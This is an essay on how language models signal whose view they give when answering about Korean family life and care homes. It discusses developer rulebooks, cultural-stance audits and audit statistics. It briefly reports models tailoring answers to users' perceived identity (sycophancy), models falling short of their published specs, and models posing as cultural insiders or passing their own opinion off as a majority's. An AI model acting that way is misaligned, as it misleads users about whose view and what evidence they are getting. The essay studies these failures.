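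Listeners understand this because they can see the politician and know what interpreters do. Goffman used the term "footing" for the stance a speaker takes towards their words and their listeners. He noticed that people change footing all the time in conversation, often by changing their tone of voice. A model's written answer has no tone of voice, so the wording has to show whose view each statement expresses.

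| Role | Who utters the words | Who composes them | Who is committed to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The model | The model, or a person it quotes | The model, to the claim that Koreans hold the belief; those Koreans, to the belief itself |
| Speaking for a group as its delegate | The model | The group, or someone whose text it has approved | The group |
| Speaking as an imagined member | The model | The model | Only the character, within the fiction |
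| Own view | The model | The model | The model |

If a model writes "We Koreans don't do that" without anyone's approval, it presents its own sentence as the view of fifty million people. The imagined daughter may use almost the same words, but a reader who knows she is imaginary won't take them as the view of any real person.

Goffman's scheme is a little too simple for reports. The linguist Stephen Levinson argued in 1988 that it needed finer divisions, partly because the person who originates a message may not be the person who words it. When a model paraphrases a woman in Daegu, it puts her sentiment in its own words. If the model chose the word "abandonment" for what she described, the answer shouldn't present that word as hers.

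It is also fair to doubt that a model can be committed to anything, though one with a stable view can at least respond to objections and drop the view when its reasons fail. The developer may not want to be the principal either. In the October 2025 version of its public rulebook, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to remind users who press them to take a side that the response doesn't necessarily reflect the developer's view.

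To mark its role, the model has to make clear whose view it is giving. "In a 2024 government survey" introduces a report, "the association's members voted" introduces a delegate's statement, and "I think" introduces the model's own view. "As an AI" doesn't mark a role, because it is true in all three. One marker is usually enough for a short answer that stays in one role.

When a model changes role partway through an answer, it should mark the change in the sentence where it happens. For example, a model might write, "Many older Koreans see a care home as a failure of duty. Their parents gave up everything for them. It is only right to repay that." The first sentence reports a view. The second could be part of that view or the model's own claim, and the third is a moral judgement attributed to nobody. A clearer version would be: "Many older Koreans see a care home as a failure of duty. They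 say that their parents gave up everything for them and that it is only right to repay that. I agree that children owe their parents a lot, but I don't think they have to repay it by doing all the nursing themselves."

### When a performed answer deceives

A model that plays a grieving daughter isn't lying if its readers or listeners know that the words are a performance, just as an actor who says "I killed my father" on stage isn't confessing. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025 for a user who wanted made-up government statistics for a satirical article. It held that the model could supply them because the model isn't lying "if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth".

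The satirist knows that the unemployment figure is invented, but readers who come across it on its own may not. Similarly, a playwright knows that the speech about lying awake the week the speaker moved their father is invented, but someone who finds it on a website for carers may not. A performed first-person answer is therefore honest when everyone likely to rely on it knows that it is performed and nobody presents it as evidence about the group.

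An undisclosed persona breaks the first of these conditions. Suppose an advice site answers questions about Korean family life under the name "Ji-woo, 45, Daegu" and doesn't say that a language model writes the answers. Even if every statement about Korean customs were accurate, readers would be wrong about who was vouching for it. They might trust Ji-woo on whether a mother will forgive her children because they think she has been through it. The creator of Bush Legend misled many viewers in this way, even when the facts about animals were right. A disclosure on a page that few people open doesn't help much, so the site should put it next to the name.

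An unexplained "we" is a smaller deception, but a model can commit it by accident. "We usually wait until the eldest son agrees" implies that the writer belongs to a Korean family and knows the custom from experience. Other uses are harmless, as in "we can see from the survey that opinion has changed", where "we" means the writer and the reader. The problem arises when the model counts itself as a member of a culture without being asked to play one.

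The model can also present its own opinion as a report. "Most people would understand your decision" looks like a claim about other people that a survey could test. But if the model has no such survey and would have written the sentence anyway to comfort the daughter, it is giving its own view and attributing it to a majority to make it more convincing. "I think your decision is understandable" is just as kind, and she can tell whose opinion it is. This deception is harder to notice than a false "we" because honest reports normally attribute views to other people too.

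Markers can also get lost. A hospital manager might ask a model to speak as a Korean daughter, then copy the best paragraph onto a slide without the line that introduced it as fiction. If a text is likely to be copied elsewhere, the model can build the marker into it by writing "A daughter in this position might feel that she had broken a promise" instead of "I felt that I had broken a promise." The manager could still remove the marker, but would have to do it on purpose.

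### OpenAI's rules for its models

Developers make many of these choices before anyone asks a question. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, contains rules on when a model may take a stance. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The October 2025 version set out detailed rules on moral questions, though OpenAI may since have changed some of the wording and examples.

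In that version, OpenAI told its models to answer most moral questions by presenting relevant context, including laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. Its example was "Should euthanasia be legal?" This in effect made reporting the default role for moral questions. A model that followed this rule closely would have told the daughter what Koreans and others think about care homes without giving its own view.

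OpenAI made an exception for violations of fundamental human rights. When asked whether genocide is justified or whether slavery should be legal, a model should clearly say that these are wrong. OpenAI also told models to answer plainly when there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, so they wouldn't treat "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?" as complex.

The difficult cases fall between these easy examples and euthanasia. OpenAI came closer to one when it imagined a user asking what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. A jirga is a council of elders that settles disputes under customary law. The approved answer explained this, said why communities value jirgas, and mentioned that some rulings had drawn criticism for conflicting with national law or international human rights standards. OpenAI rejected an answer which added that modern courts should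 probably replace jirgas, calling it "judgmental" and lacking in cultural respect.

OpenAI was right to reject that answer, but a better reason than disrespect is that the user had asked for a report and received the model's own view, unmarked. "People still use them, and rightly so" would have been respectful but had the same fault. The approved answer could also be more specific about who values jirgas and who criticises them, since the men who sit on a council and a woman whose case it decides may disagree.

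The jirga question becomes harder if the user then asks whether it is wrong for a council to settle a feud by giving a girl in marriage to the other family, as some councils have done. The user is now asking for a judgement, and handing over a girl as compensation is close enough to slavery that the exception should apply. A model could call the practice wrong and report that many Afghans oppose it, without condemning jirgas in general. The 2025 rules didn't define how serious a violation had to be, so a model had to judge this itself.

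OpenAI allowed a model to argue for almost any position on request. A user could ask for the case for limiting buildings to three storeys and get a one-sided essay, which is honest because the user chose the side. OpenAI also approved an answer to a user who insisted that the model pick a side in a debate. The model flipped an imaginary coin and announced "YES", which is honest because the coin flip makes it clear that the answer is not anyone's opinion.

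Developers who build products on OpenAI's models could also choose which side the model took. In one example, a developer told the model to answer as someone opposed to affirmative action. A user then asked, "Do you believe in affirmative action?", and OpenAI approved a reply that began with "No" and gave an argument. OpenAI acknowledged that the user "may not be aware" of the developer's instruction. In Goffman's terms, the model composed and uttered the answer and the developer was the principal, but the user had good reason to think the model was the principal.

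This matters a great deal when the developer has something to sell. A company that runs care homes could put a chatbot on its website and tell it to answer as someone who favours them. A daughter who asked it "Is it wrong?" would get a confident "No", and might mistake an advertisement for advice. The company could avoid this by having the chatbot introduce itself as the company's assistant and say that the company thinks care homes are often a good choice.

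OpenAI's defence was that developers need broad freedom to customise models, and in many products this does no harm. People who consult a church's chatbot expect the church's teaching. OpenAI also warned developers that some kinds of intentional deception violate its usage policies. In ChatGPT itself, it didn't want third parties' customisation to introduce biases that could make it harder for users to form informed opinions. Whether a developer's viewpoint deceives a user therefore depends largely on whether the product makes that viewpoint obvious, and a model may not have enough information to determine this.

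### What changed in 2026

OpenAI revised the Spec several times in the following year. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention minor edits in both the December 2025 and August 2026 updates but list no change to the rule on objectivity. The larger October 2026 revision organised the Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and says that they are similar in philosophy and practice, and that the order in which a model ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users is basically the same.

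Accounts of the new rule on taking sides differ in a way that affects the care-home question. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes users and developers explicitly asking the model to take a particular perspective. The model can follow a request like "Argue that care homes are wrong" without agreeing that they are. If a user asks "What do you think?", which specifies no perspective, the model has to give its own view or decline. A rule that allows the model to argue for an assigned perspective doesn't necessarily allow it to give its own view.

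Anthropic took a somewhat different approach in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. By default, Anthropic wanted Claude to keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself, but it could say that it had a view and was declining to share it. In 2025 OpenAI had approved "I don't have any opinions on that" as a reply to the question about affirmative action. If a model does have a stable view, Anthropic's version is more honest and reveals no more of what that view is.

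The constitution also separated sincere assertions from performative ones, such as a persuasive essay or role-play the user has requested, and applied its honesty rules only to the sincere ones. Users need this distinction when a persona is talking, but a model can apply it only if it recognises which kind of assertion the user expects.

Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned three developers' rules into test prompts, 20 for each rule, and had each developer's own model judge whether its answers followed them. Anthropic's models scored 0.816 out of 1, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. Those models are now out of date, and the judges sometimes read the rules too literally. For example, they marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's rule on emergencies called for a disclaimer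 and generic advice. But OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models did not fully reflect its Model Spec, so anyone who needs a particular behaviour has to test for it.

### Answers that change with the user's identity

A user who writes "I'm Korean" before asking about care homes has not asked the model to argue from a Korean point of view. Under the 2025 Spec, users could override the rule on objectivity only explicitly. The new version keeps the rule as a stronger default, and according to Newsroom America, the model should not infer that users want a particular perspective "merely from what it thinks they want to hear".

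Models have often made that inference. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave models political questions from imaginary users who first described themselves as, for example, liberal or conservative. Larger models were more likely to give the answer that such a user would prefer. Those models are very old, but more recent ones have reacted to much weaker cues. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) studied signs of identity in the way users wrote, in five areas including medicine, law and politics. When users asked factual questions about politics, older people were more likely to get conservative-leaning answers and younger people liberal-leaning ones. Naming a country made only a small difference to the advice in Jeripity Venkata's tests of 2026 models, so the problem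 may be milder for nationality, or for newer models.

It would be a mistake to ignore identity altogether. A family in Busan may qualify for South Korea's public long-term care insurance, while a family in Los Angeles has to deal with American insurers. A mother who speaks only Korean could be lonely in a home where nobody else speaks Korean. These facts can properly change the advice, and the model can explain why they matter.

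A change of verdict needs the same kind of explanation. "Since you're Korean, I assumed that duty matters more to you than independence" would sound presumptuous to many Koreans, so the model shouldn't silently act on that assumption either. If the user has said that duty matters most to him, the model can reason from his values and mark them as his: "If you think a son must do the caring himself unless he can't, then the question is whether you still can." Here the model is drawing out the consequences of the user's own premise, not giving its own view or reporting on Koreans, and he can reject the premise if he dislikes the conclusion.

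### How the roles relate to pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making models serve people with different values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions considered acceptable in public debate. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a particular perspective when someone asks for it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

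Overton pluralism, in which a model lists the reasonable answers to a question, resembles reporting on a culture but sets a different standard. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, whereas a report should include a common belief even if the model considers it unreasonable. The list also needn't show how many people hold each answer, so a position that 2 percent of Koreans hold could appear next to one that 65 percent hold, with nothing to show the reader which is more common.

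Steerable pluralism is closest to speaking as an imagined member of the group. But successful steering only means that the answer reflects the requested perspective. It doesn't entitle the model to speak for the group, and later readers won't necessarily know that somebody requested the perspective. The son who wants advice based on his own sense of duty is also steering the model, but he doesn't want it to pretend to be anyone.

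The match is worst for distributional pluralism. Suppose a model perfectly reproduced the 2024 survey of South Koreans aged 40 to 64, and 1,000 people asked it who should support ageing parents. About 650 would be told that family, government and society should share the responsibility, 167 that the family alone should bear it, and 134 that parents should provide for themselves. This would suit someone who wanted a simulated survey sample. But each person who wanted advice would get one of these answers more or less at random, without knowing that others got different ones. A report could give all of them the percentages in one sentence.

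The three measures are covering the range of opinion, adopting a requested perspective and matching a population. None of them describes a model that gives its own view, such as one that always says care homes can be acceptable. That model can still respect pluralism by reporting the main positions first and then saying which one it finds more convincing. A developer who scored it only on these three measures might train it to have no view at all.

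### Five worked prompts

**"My brother says no decent Korean would put our mother in a care home. Is he right?"** Evidence alone can't settle this, because if the user pointed to a neighbour who had done it, her brother could reply that the neighbour isn't decent. The model should separate the fact from the judgement: "Many Korean families do use care homes, so he's wrong if he means that Koreans don't. I also think he's wrong if he means that a good person couldn't. I'd be more worried about whether the home is good and whether your mother agrees to go. What would he like to happen instead?" The words "I also think" mark the move from reporting to giving its own view. The model has heard only one side, so it answers the brother's claim without judging him.

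A user who asks "Is it wrong in Korea to put a parent in a care home?" could be asking about the law, about what Koreans think, or about whether it is wrong to do this there. These readings are close enough that one short answer can cover all three: "It's legal. Koreans disagree about who should look after ageing parents, though in a 2024 government survey only about 17 percent of people aged 40 to 64 said it was up to the family alone. The survey didn't ask about care homes. My own view is that it isn't wrong in itself, in Korea or anywhere else. Are you deciding this for someone in your family?" A student can use the survey figure and ignore the rest, while a son making the decision will probably reply with the facts the model needs to say something more useful.

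**"Write a speech for my play in which a Korean daughter defends putting her father in a home."** The model should write the speech in the first person and let the daughter be as one-sided as she likes. A disclaimer in the middle would ruin the speech, and the playwright doesn't need one because they asked for fiction. After the speech, the model could add: "I invented her, so you may want to ask a few Korean readers whether she sounds real." It shouldn't claim to have based her on real interviews unless it has read some and can name them.

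Suppose a user asks a model to "write a statement from the Korean community about care homes for our hospital's website." How the model should respond depends on who is asking. If the user is a hospital administrator, the model would be composing a position and attributing it to people who have never seen it. It can instead offer to draft a letter asking local Korean organisations for their views, or a paragraph in the hospital's own name that reports published surveys. If the user is the secretary of a Korean seniors' association who will put the draft to a vote, the model can write "we" throughout, because it is ghostwriting a statement that becomes the members' own if they adopt it. The model usually can't verify that the user is the secretary, so it should head the page "Draft for members' approval".

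A nurse is practising a conversation with a model playing a patient's daughter, who has just reacted angrily to the mention of a care home. The nurse types, "Is that really how Korean families feel? I'm meeting one at three." She is asking sincerely and is about to act on the answer. If the model replied as the daughter, "Yes, we would all be insulted," the nurse would go into the meeting expecting a real family to react like an invented character. The model should drop the role and say so: "I'm stepping out of the role. I'm an AI, and I made this daughter up, so you can't predict the family's reaction from hers. You could start by asking who they'd like to have in the room and what they already know about the options. Do you want to carry on practising?"

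The nurse's meaning is less clear if she asks the character, "Did you feel guilty afterwards?" The question could be part of the exercise, or she could be curious about real Korean daughters. The model can answer in character if she is clearly still rehearsing. Otherwise it should step out briefly, because an unnecessary interruption takes a few seconds, while a misunderstanding could affect how she treats a family.

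A developer's instructions can keep a model from making its role plain. OpenAI's 2025 rule against lying was a default that developers could explicitly override, and in one approved example a bot called Fred avoided telling a user which model it was based on. Under Anthropic's constitution, which was stricter on one point, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even while playing a persona. The developer of the nurse's training tool might want to write "never break character" into the instructions to keep the exercise realistic, but should add an exception for questions about real patients and families.

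## Checking a model's answers

A developer who tells a model to mark its roles still has to check whether it does. Reading a handful of answers isn't enough, because a model may write a careful report about Korea in one conversation and "we Koreans" in the next. Two research teams have given models thousands of prompts and measured whether the answers took an insider's or an outsider's stance. Neither team measured honesty directly, but their methods can help anyone planning a smaller check.

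### InsideOut

*InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) had five models write interviews between a journalist and a local person. A prompt might ask for an interview about Zambian culture with Chipo, a 30-year-old dancer. Four templates, five ages, four names and five occupations gave 400 prompts for each country, or 4,000 for ten countries. The prompts didn't say where the journalist came from, so the models had to choose. A journalist who asks an American how Thanksgiving has changed since childhood sounds like an insider, while one who asks what Thanksgiving is sounds like an outsider.

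Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged whether each interviewer's language suggested that "they are not part of the interviewee's culture". The table shows the outsider share, which is the share of "yes" answers, for GPT-4o.

| Country | Scripts with an outsider's stance |
|---|---|
| United States | 6.50% |
| China | 42.22% |
| Pakistan | 46.94% |
| India | 50.91% |
| Mexico | 57.31% |
| Zambia | 59.84% |
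| Russia | 61.54% |
| United Arab Emirates | 62.47% |
| Cuba | 70.22% |
| Papua New Guinea | 72.53% |

Wan and colleagues compare the United States with the average of the other nine countries. For GPT-4o those nine shares add up to 523.98, so the gap is

523.98/9 − 6.50 = 58.22 − 6.50 = 51.72 percentage points

The gaps for the other four models ranged from 38.94 to 52.39 points. A second measure, the standard deviation of the ten shares, also reflects differences among the other nine countries, which can be large. Mistral wrote the journalist as an outsider in 21 percent of the Indian scripts and 85 percent of those from Papua New Guinea. The list includes no Western European country, so the results can't show whether the models treat the whole West as home or only the United States.

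Judging stance is hard even for people. Two student volunteers labelled 100 of GPT-4o's scripts, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With o4-mini added as a third judge, a similar measure fell to 0.53, the best result among seven candidate judges. Random errors of this size couldn't easily create a 50-point gap. But a judge that took any mention of an unfamiliar custom as a sign of an outsider could create part of that gap, and the overall agreement figure wouldn't reveal it.

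### What the remedies changed

The gap may exist because models know less about Zambia than about America. Wan and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit before it wrote, but this did not make the scripts more even. Adding guidelines on fair interviewing to the prompt worked better, and having models criticise and rewrite their drafts worked better still. With one agent as critic and another as reviser, the gap shrank by an average of about 63 percent across the five models. GPT-4o did best with up to three rounds of criticism and rewriting, which cut its gap by more than three-quarters. These tests used a subset of 500 prompts, 50 for each country.

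GPT-4o's scripts became more even because its journalist became an outsider nearly everywhere. In one example, the model wrote an interview about Thanksgiving with Henry, a 50-year-old American writer. The reviewing agent flagged the script for relying on readers' knowledge of the holiday. After two rewrites, the journalist asked Henry how he would explain Thanksgiving to someone unfamiliar with it. That is an improvement for readers in Lusaka, but readers of a local paper in Ohio would find the question strange.

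| Model | Outsider share, United States | Average of the other nine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full test | 6.50% | 58.22% | 51.72 |
| GPT-4o after repeated rewriting, subset | 80.43% | 92.94% | 12.51 |
| Imaginary model, outsider everywhere | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Imaginary model, insider everywhere | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of the measure, which captures equal treatment but not honesty. A model that posed as a local in all ten countries would also have a standard deviation of zero, so it would score as perfectly even. If it did the same when answering users in its own voice, it would falsely tell Zambians, Cubans and Americans that it was one of them. Wan and colleagues accept this consequence, since they define fairness as a consistent stance, whether insider or outsider. Equal treatment is still worth measuring, because a model that treats American customs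 as normal and everyone else's as curiosities gives a distorted picture of both.

The task also limits what the audit can show about honesty. The journalist is a character in a script that the user asked for, so the model isn't lying when it makes the journalist sound Zambian. An honesty audit needs answers that the model gives as itself.

In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) criticize this kind of target more generally. They argue that "bias" means deviation from a standard. An auditor of lending decisions can take that standard from the law, but nothing supplies one for most of what a language model writes. They would rather ask what position a model's answers come from, and whether anyone has stated that position, takes responsibility for it and can be challenged on it. Evenness can still be a useful standard, but an auditor who chooses it should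 say so and explain why. A better standard for roles is that an answer should not claim a membership the model doesn't have or hide whose view it gives, which the insider-everywhere model would fail in every country.

### FRANZ

The Reddit study by Pawar and colleagues came closer to ordinary use. Their method, FRANZ, labels each answer for insider positioning, generalisations about groups, human-like wording, and rules of good conversation such as staying relevant. The 376,350 questions came from 57 forums about seven countries. About half came from forums about India, and 27,464 came from four forums about Korea, which cover films, food, beauty products and living in Korea.

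All three models usually answered as outsiders. When an answer took an insider's stance, the judge was also more likely to label it emotional, empathetic or validating, and the reverse was largely true. Generalisations had little connection with either the insider's stance or the emotional wording. If the link between insider and emotional wording is real, it matters to the daughter deciding about a care home. "I know how heavy this is for families like ours" both comforts her and claims to share her background, and she may mistake the warmth for knowledge of Korea.

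Pawar and colleagues warn that their method may have produced part of this link. Llama labelled both kinds of wording, so its mistakes on one could be correlated with its mistakes on the other. First-person wording also affects both labels. For example, "I understand how frustrating that is" looks empathetic, and the "I" makes it look like an insider's answer. Pawar and colleagues suggest repeating the labelling with a judge from another model family, and varying the emotional content of answers while keeping the first-person wording fixed. Until then, the link is an association found by only one family of judges.

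The definition of an insider also makes it harder to check a model's honesty. The people who checked the judge's labels were told to look for words such as "I" and "we", but also for a nuanced perspective instead of surface knowledge. By that rule, "Some families speak of it as a lapse in *hyo*" might count as an insider's sentence, although it is an honest report. A high insider share could therefore mean that a model knows a lot about a culture or that it pretends to belong to one. An auditor should label knowledge and claims of membership separately.

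The questions came from forums such as AskARussian, where people put questions to members, and the models saw the forum's name with each question. A model that answered "we" was accepting a role that the question offered. The "we" was still inaccurate, because the model wasn't Russian, but models may use it less often when a user simply asks an assistant about Russia.

### Members of the culture as judges

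Models did most of the labelling in both audits, and a model can miss things that members of a culture notice at once. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 37 people in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and India to judge AI-generated images of their cultures. The participants wrote the prompts, commented on the images by themselves, and then discussed them in four-hour workshops.

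Some complaints were about factual errors, such as the wrong shape for Colombo's Lotus Tower. Others were about things a checklist of facts would not catch. Sri Lankans noticed the absence of the post offices and railway stations they saw every day. An Indian participant noticed that a sari belonged to a particular region. Another objected to a picture of people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, where nobody would do that. Pakistanis could accept that some men have beards and still dislike the implication when every man in the pictures had one.

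Qadri and colleagues sort these complaints into incorrectness, missingness, specificity, coherence and connotation. They studied only images, but the categories seem to suit text as well. A report on Korean care homes could have all its figures right but omit who pays, describe families in terms that would fit Japanese families equally well, and leave the impression that Koreans who use the homes are cold.

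The participants also disagreed with one another. Some Pakistanis wanted pictures of women in Western clothes to show that the country was modern, while others thought traditional dress represented more women. One participant described egg-breaking contests at Nauroz, the new year festival, in the northern town of Skardu, and another had never heard of anyone celebrating Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. An auditor who averaged their scores would lose these disagreements, which were the most useful information the participants gave.

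Outsiders are poor substitutes for locals when checking a model's answers about a culture. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people living outside a region were more likely than locals to accept exaggerated pictures of it as representative. In the paper's own project, civil-society organisations in India helped decide what to test in health chatbots. Fifteen speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote the questions and rated the answers. When models rated the same answers, they gave very stable scores in a narrow range, while the people gave more varied scores and responded more to nuances of language and to missing information.

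*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of community members with current judge models. Nineteen members of five African communities scored AI-generated illustrated stories about living with diabetes from 0 to 100, and five models scored the same stories. For the Luo of western Kenya, the models' scores correlated closely with the members' (0.82 to 0.89). For the AmaXhosa of South Africa, no model's scores correlated with the members' to a statistically reliable degree. Members of the Xichangana community in Mozambique gave their stories an average of 24.5, but the models scored them 35 to 45 points higher.

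Members also caught errors that fluent prose can hide. One story treated *umxhentso*, a Xhosa dance, as something to eat. Other stories contained no mistakes, but an AmaXhosa participant said that anybody from any culture could have told one of them. A judge model looking for errors would probably pass such a story.

The members were an imperfect standard because they sometimes disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the Hausa judges reached 0.81 and the Xichangana judges 0.33. The Xichangana figure was low largely because those judges gave nearly all the stories low scores and differed only over how low. They still agreed that the stories were bad, which is what a developer most needed to know.

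The form of the test also affects what members can find. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, concluded that models can answer multiple-choice questions by matching patterns, without understanding the culture. Most of the models they tested knew very little about Igbo culture even in English, and switching to Igbo mainly made their language worse. A fluent answer in Korean is therefore weak evidence that a model knows about Korea, and a clumsy answer may still be accurate.

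### What user reports can add

Users run into failures that test designers are unlikely to think of. *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), from the language model company Cohere, describes a survey of 81 volunteers from more than 22 countries. One person asked in Kajkavian, a Croatian dialect, whether tram eleven was having problems and couldn't get an answer, although a similar question about Toronto worked in English, even with local nicknames for the line. Someone in Egypt asked what a wedding costs and got estimates unrelated to actual prices there.

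In the survey, 63 percent said that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once. Someone who uses a model every day needs only one bad answer to be counted, so the share of bad answers could be below 1 percent. The volunteers came through social media and research contacts, half worked in technology or engineering, and Cohere didn't ask which models they meant. Reports like these are good for deciding what to test, but they can't show how often a particular model fails.

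### An audit of 200 answers

Suppose a Korean community centre wants to put a chatbot on its website and has a few weeks to check it. The staff could start with 25 questions collected from the people who will use it. These should include questions about what Koreans think, requests for advice, a few requests for a character's speech, and some ambiguous questions, such as "Is it wrong to put an ageing parent in a care home?" Open answers are better than multiple choice because they can show whether the model makes clear when it is speaking for Koreans, reporting what they think or giving its own view.

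The staff would then write versions of each question that differ in only one detail. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a good example of this in *CompAIssionate Other*. They placed one sentence, such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm gay", before the unchanged text of posts by people in distress. As controls, they used majority identities such as "I'm White", the sentences "I'm a student" and "I'm a teacher", and no added sentence. The six models' handling of risk changed relatively little. But when the identity was a marginalised one, several models more often blamed the distress on hardship connected with it, although the writer had never made that connection.

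For the community centre, the four versions of each question could open with "I'm Korean", "I'm German", "I'm a teacher" or no introduction. Asking every version twice shows how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. That makes 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 answers. Each should come from a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers don't influence it. The staff should record the date, the model's version, the developer's instructions and whether the model could search the web, since a fault may come from any of these. They can repeat the audit in Korean later.

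Two annotators then read the answers separately, without seeing which opening produced them. They label each passage as reporting, speaking for a group, speaking as an imagined member of one or giving the model's own view, and note any claim to belong to a culture. They mark an answer as faulty if it changes role without making that clear, for instance by following a survey figure with "A parent belongs at home" and not saying whose view that is.

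Suppose both annotators find a fault in 24 answers, both find none in 164, and they differ on 12, with each alone in finding a fault in six. They agree on 188 of 200 answers, or 94 percent. That sounds excellent, but each annotator marked 15 percent of answers as faulty. Two people who did that at random would agree on

0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745

or 74.5 percent of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved: (0.94 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.76. This is good for such a task. They should discuss the 12 disputed answers and write down the rule they settle on, because the next annotators will meet the same cases. If they decide that six of the 12 are faulty, the total is 30 faults in 200 answers.

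### How much to read into 30 faults

Thirty faults in 200 answers is 15 percent, but another set of questions would have given a somewhat different figure. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.025

and 1.96 times this gives the usual 95 percent margin, about 5 points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 20 percent.

The answers aren't independent, though, because eight come from each question. If the model errs once on a question about funeral customs, it will probably err on it again. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same question, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, and the margin widens from 5 points to nearly 8. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models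 are 40 to 60 percent too small. For related questions, it recommends resampling whole questions. The staff would have a computer draw 25 questions at random from their 25, allowing repeats, recalculate the fault rate, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives a more realistic range.

The matched openings can show where the faults come from. The counts below are invented.

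| Opening | Faulty answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| "I'm a teacher" | 5 |
| "I'm German" | 6 |
| "I'm Korean" | 14 |

This pattern would suggest that the model blurs its roles when the user appears to be Korean. If "I'm a teacher" had also produced 14 faults, any personal detail might have been enough to cause them. The difference between 5 and 14 faults out of 50 is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points even before allowing for repeated questions. An audit this small can therefore detect only large effects. Comparing the openings question by question usually narrows the margin, because a hard question tends to be hard under every opening. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this approach for comparing two models.

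Averages across cultures can hide opposite errors. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, models' advice was on average more individualist than survey answers. The gap was as large as 1.85 points for Nigeria, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist. A centre that also serves Vietnamese families should report the results for them separately.

Members should judge the content of the answers, since the role labels don't cover it. Six Koreans might each read 40 answers alone and then meet to discuss them. The group should include someone who has moved a parent into a care home, someone who has refused to, a care worker and at least one person old enough to be the parent. Ochieng and colleagues first gave their judges a week of practice on 20 stories, and paid them with vouchers. The group can judge whether a report leaves out something important and whether an imagined daughter is believable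 or shows signs of misportrayal. They shouldn't have to vouch for survey figures, which the staff can look up, and their vote can't decide whether the model's own view is right. The staff should keep this result separate from the count of role faults, because an answer can be honest about its role but wrong about Korea.

A larger organisation might want a model to label thousands of answers. It would then need to correct for the judge's errors, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain. People first label a sample of answers, which shows what share of faulty answers the judge catches (its sensitivity) and what share of sound ones it passes (its specificity). Then

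true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 15 percent of answers, and is right about 90 percent of the answers that should be flagged and 90 percent of those that shouldn't. The share that should be flagged is (0.15 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.0625, or about 6 percent. In a batch of 200 answers, roughly 19 of the 30 flags would be false alarms. Ochieng and colleagues' results suggest that the organisation should measure the judge's errors separately for each community. With only 200 answers, it is simpler for people to read them all.

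Some faults are serious even when rare, such as a model telling a frightened user, "I'm Korean too, and I went through this with my own mother." If the annotators find no such answer among 200 independent ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, or 150 answers on a site that answers 10,000 questions a month.
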